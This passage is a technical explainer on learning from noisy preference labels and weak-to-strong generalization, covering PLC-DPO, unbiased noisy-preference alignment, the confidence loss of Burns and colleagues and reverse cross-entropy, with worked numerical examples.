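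Real preference errors are unlikely to be random flips, because people should disagree most when two answers are about equally good. *PLC-DPO* (2026) argues that most robust methods treat every pair as either correct or flipped and overlook pairs with no real preference. For such a pair the best target is 0.5, but with ε = 0.2 the smoothed loss pushes the predicted probability of the recorded winner towards 0.80, and the corrected loss pushes it towards 1. Other recent methods drop the single flip rate. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026), for example, learns a separate weight for each pair during training.

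*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) is closer to loss correction. It proves that the ideal model for clean preferences can be computed from the ideal model for noisy ones. For example, if 20% of labels are known to be flipped, a true preference of 0.90 appears in the data as 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and (0.74 − 0.2)/0.6 recovers 0.90. The calculation requires a model that has learned the average of many labels, so memorisation would undermine it too.

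### Labels from a weaker model

Language models now supply many training labels, and their mistakes can be hard to notice if the test labels come from the same source. Pavlovic and colleagues tested networks on synthetic digits that people disagreed about. Their best network trained on the original, model-made labels was 88% accurate when the test labels also came from the model, but 56% accurate against the human majority. The November 2026 study of LLM-labelled rows may have the same problem, because one language model wrote both the training and the test labels.

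In the standard experiment on this kind of supervision, the student is more capable than its teacher. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned a small pretrained model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger pretrained model on those labels. Training the larger model on correct labels gave a ceiling. The main measure is the share of the performance gap recovered:

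(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scores 70%, the student 78% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered 40% of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. Any value above zero means the student scores higher than its teacher, despite being trained on labels that include the teacher's mistakes.

To stop the student from copying those mistakes, the researchers added a confidence term to the loss. In the notation used earlier for bootstrapping, with q for the teacher's probabilities and p̂ for the student's own prediction turned into a one-hot target, the loss is the cross-entropy with the target

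(1 − ξ) q + ξ p̂

This is hard bootstrapping with a teacher's prediction in place of the recorded label, and *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* notes the link to Reed and colleagues. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) explains that ξ, the weight on the student's own predictions, rises from zero during training, so the student relies on the teacher first and on itself later. In *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024), ξ is 0.75 for large models and 0.5 for others.

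Like bootstrapping, the term can lead the student to predict one class for everything. For balanced two-class tasks, the researchers therefore set the threshold for p̂ so that half of the student's predictions fall in each class. This had little or no effect in most settings but helped significantly in a few. It is practical only with a small number of classes.

Suppose the student gives the true class a probability of 0.90 and the teacher gives it 0.30. Without the confidence term, training lowers the true class's logit with a gradient of magnitude 0.60. With the term and ξ = 0.75, the target is 0.825 and the magnitude falls to 0.08. But if the student gives the true class 0.30 and the teacher gives it 0.80, the target is only 0.20, so training moves the student further from the right answer. The term helps only if the student is usually right when the two disagree. This is more likely for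 a large pretrained model than for the untrained networks in the original bootstrapping experiments, because the pretrained model's knowledge doesn't come from the noisy labels.

*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) later tested the term on GPT-2 series models, using a dataset about harmless answers, and found a slight improvement. Reverse cross-entropy, which swaps the roles of the target and the prediction, consistently did better than the standard loss. For two classes, its gradient contains the factor p(1 − p), which shrinks when the student is confident. In the first example, it also reduces the wrong pull from 0.60 to 0.08. In the second, it still moves the student towards the right answer with a strength of 0.29, because it never uses the student's own prediction as a target.
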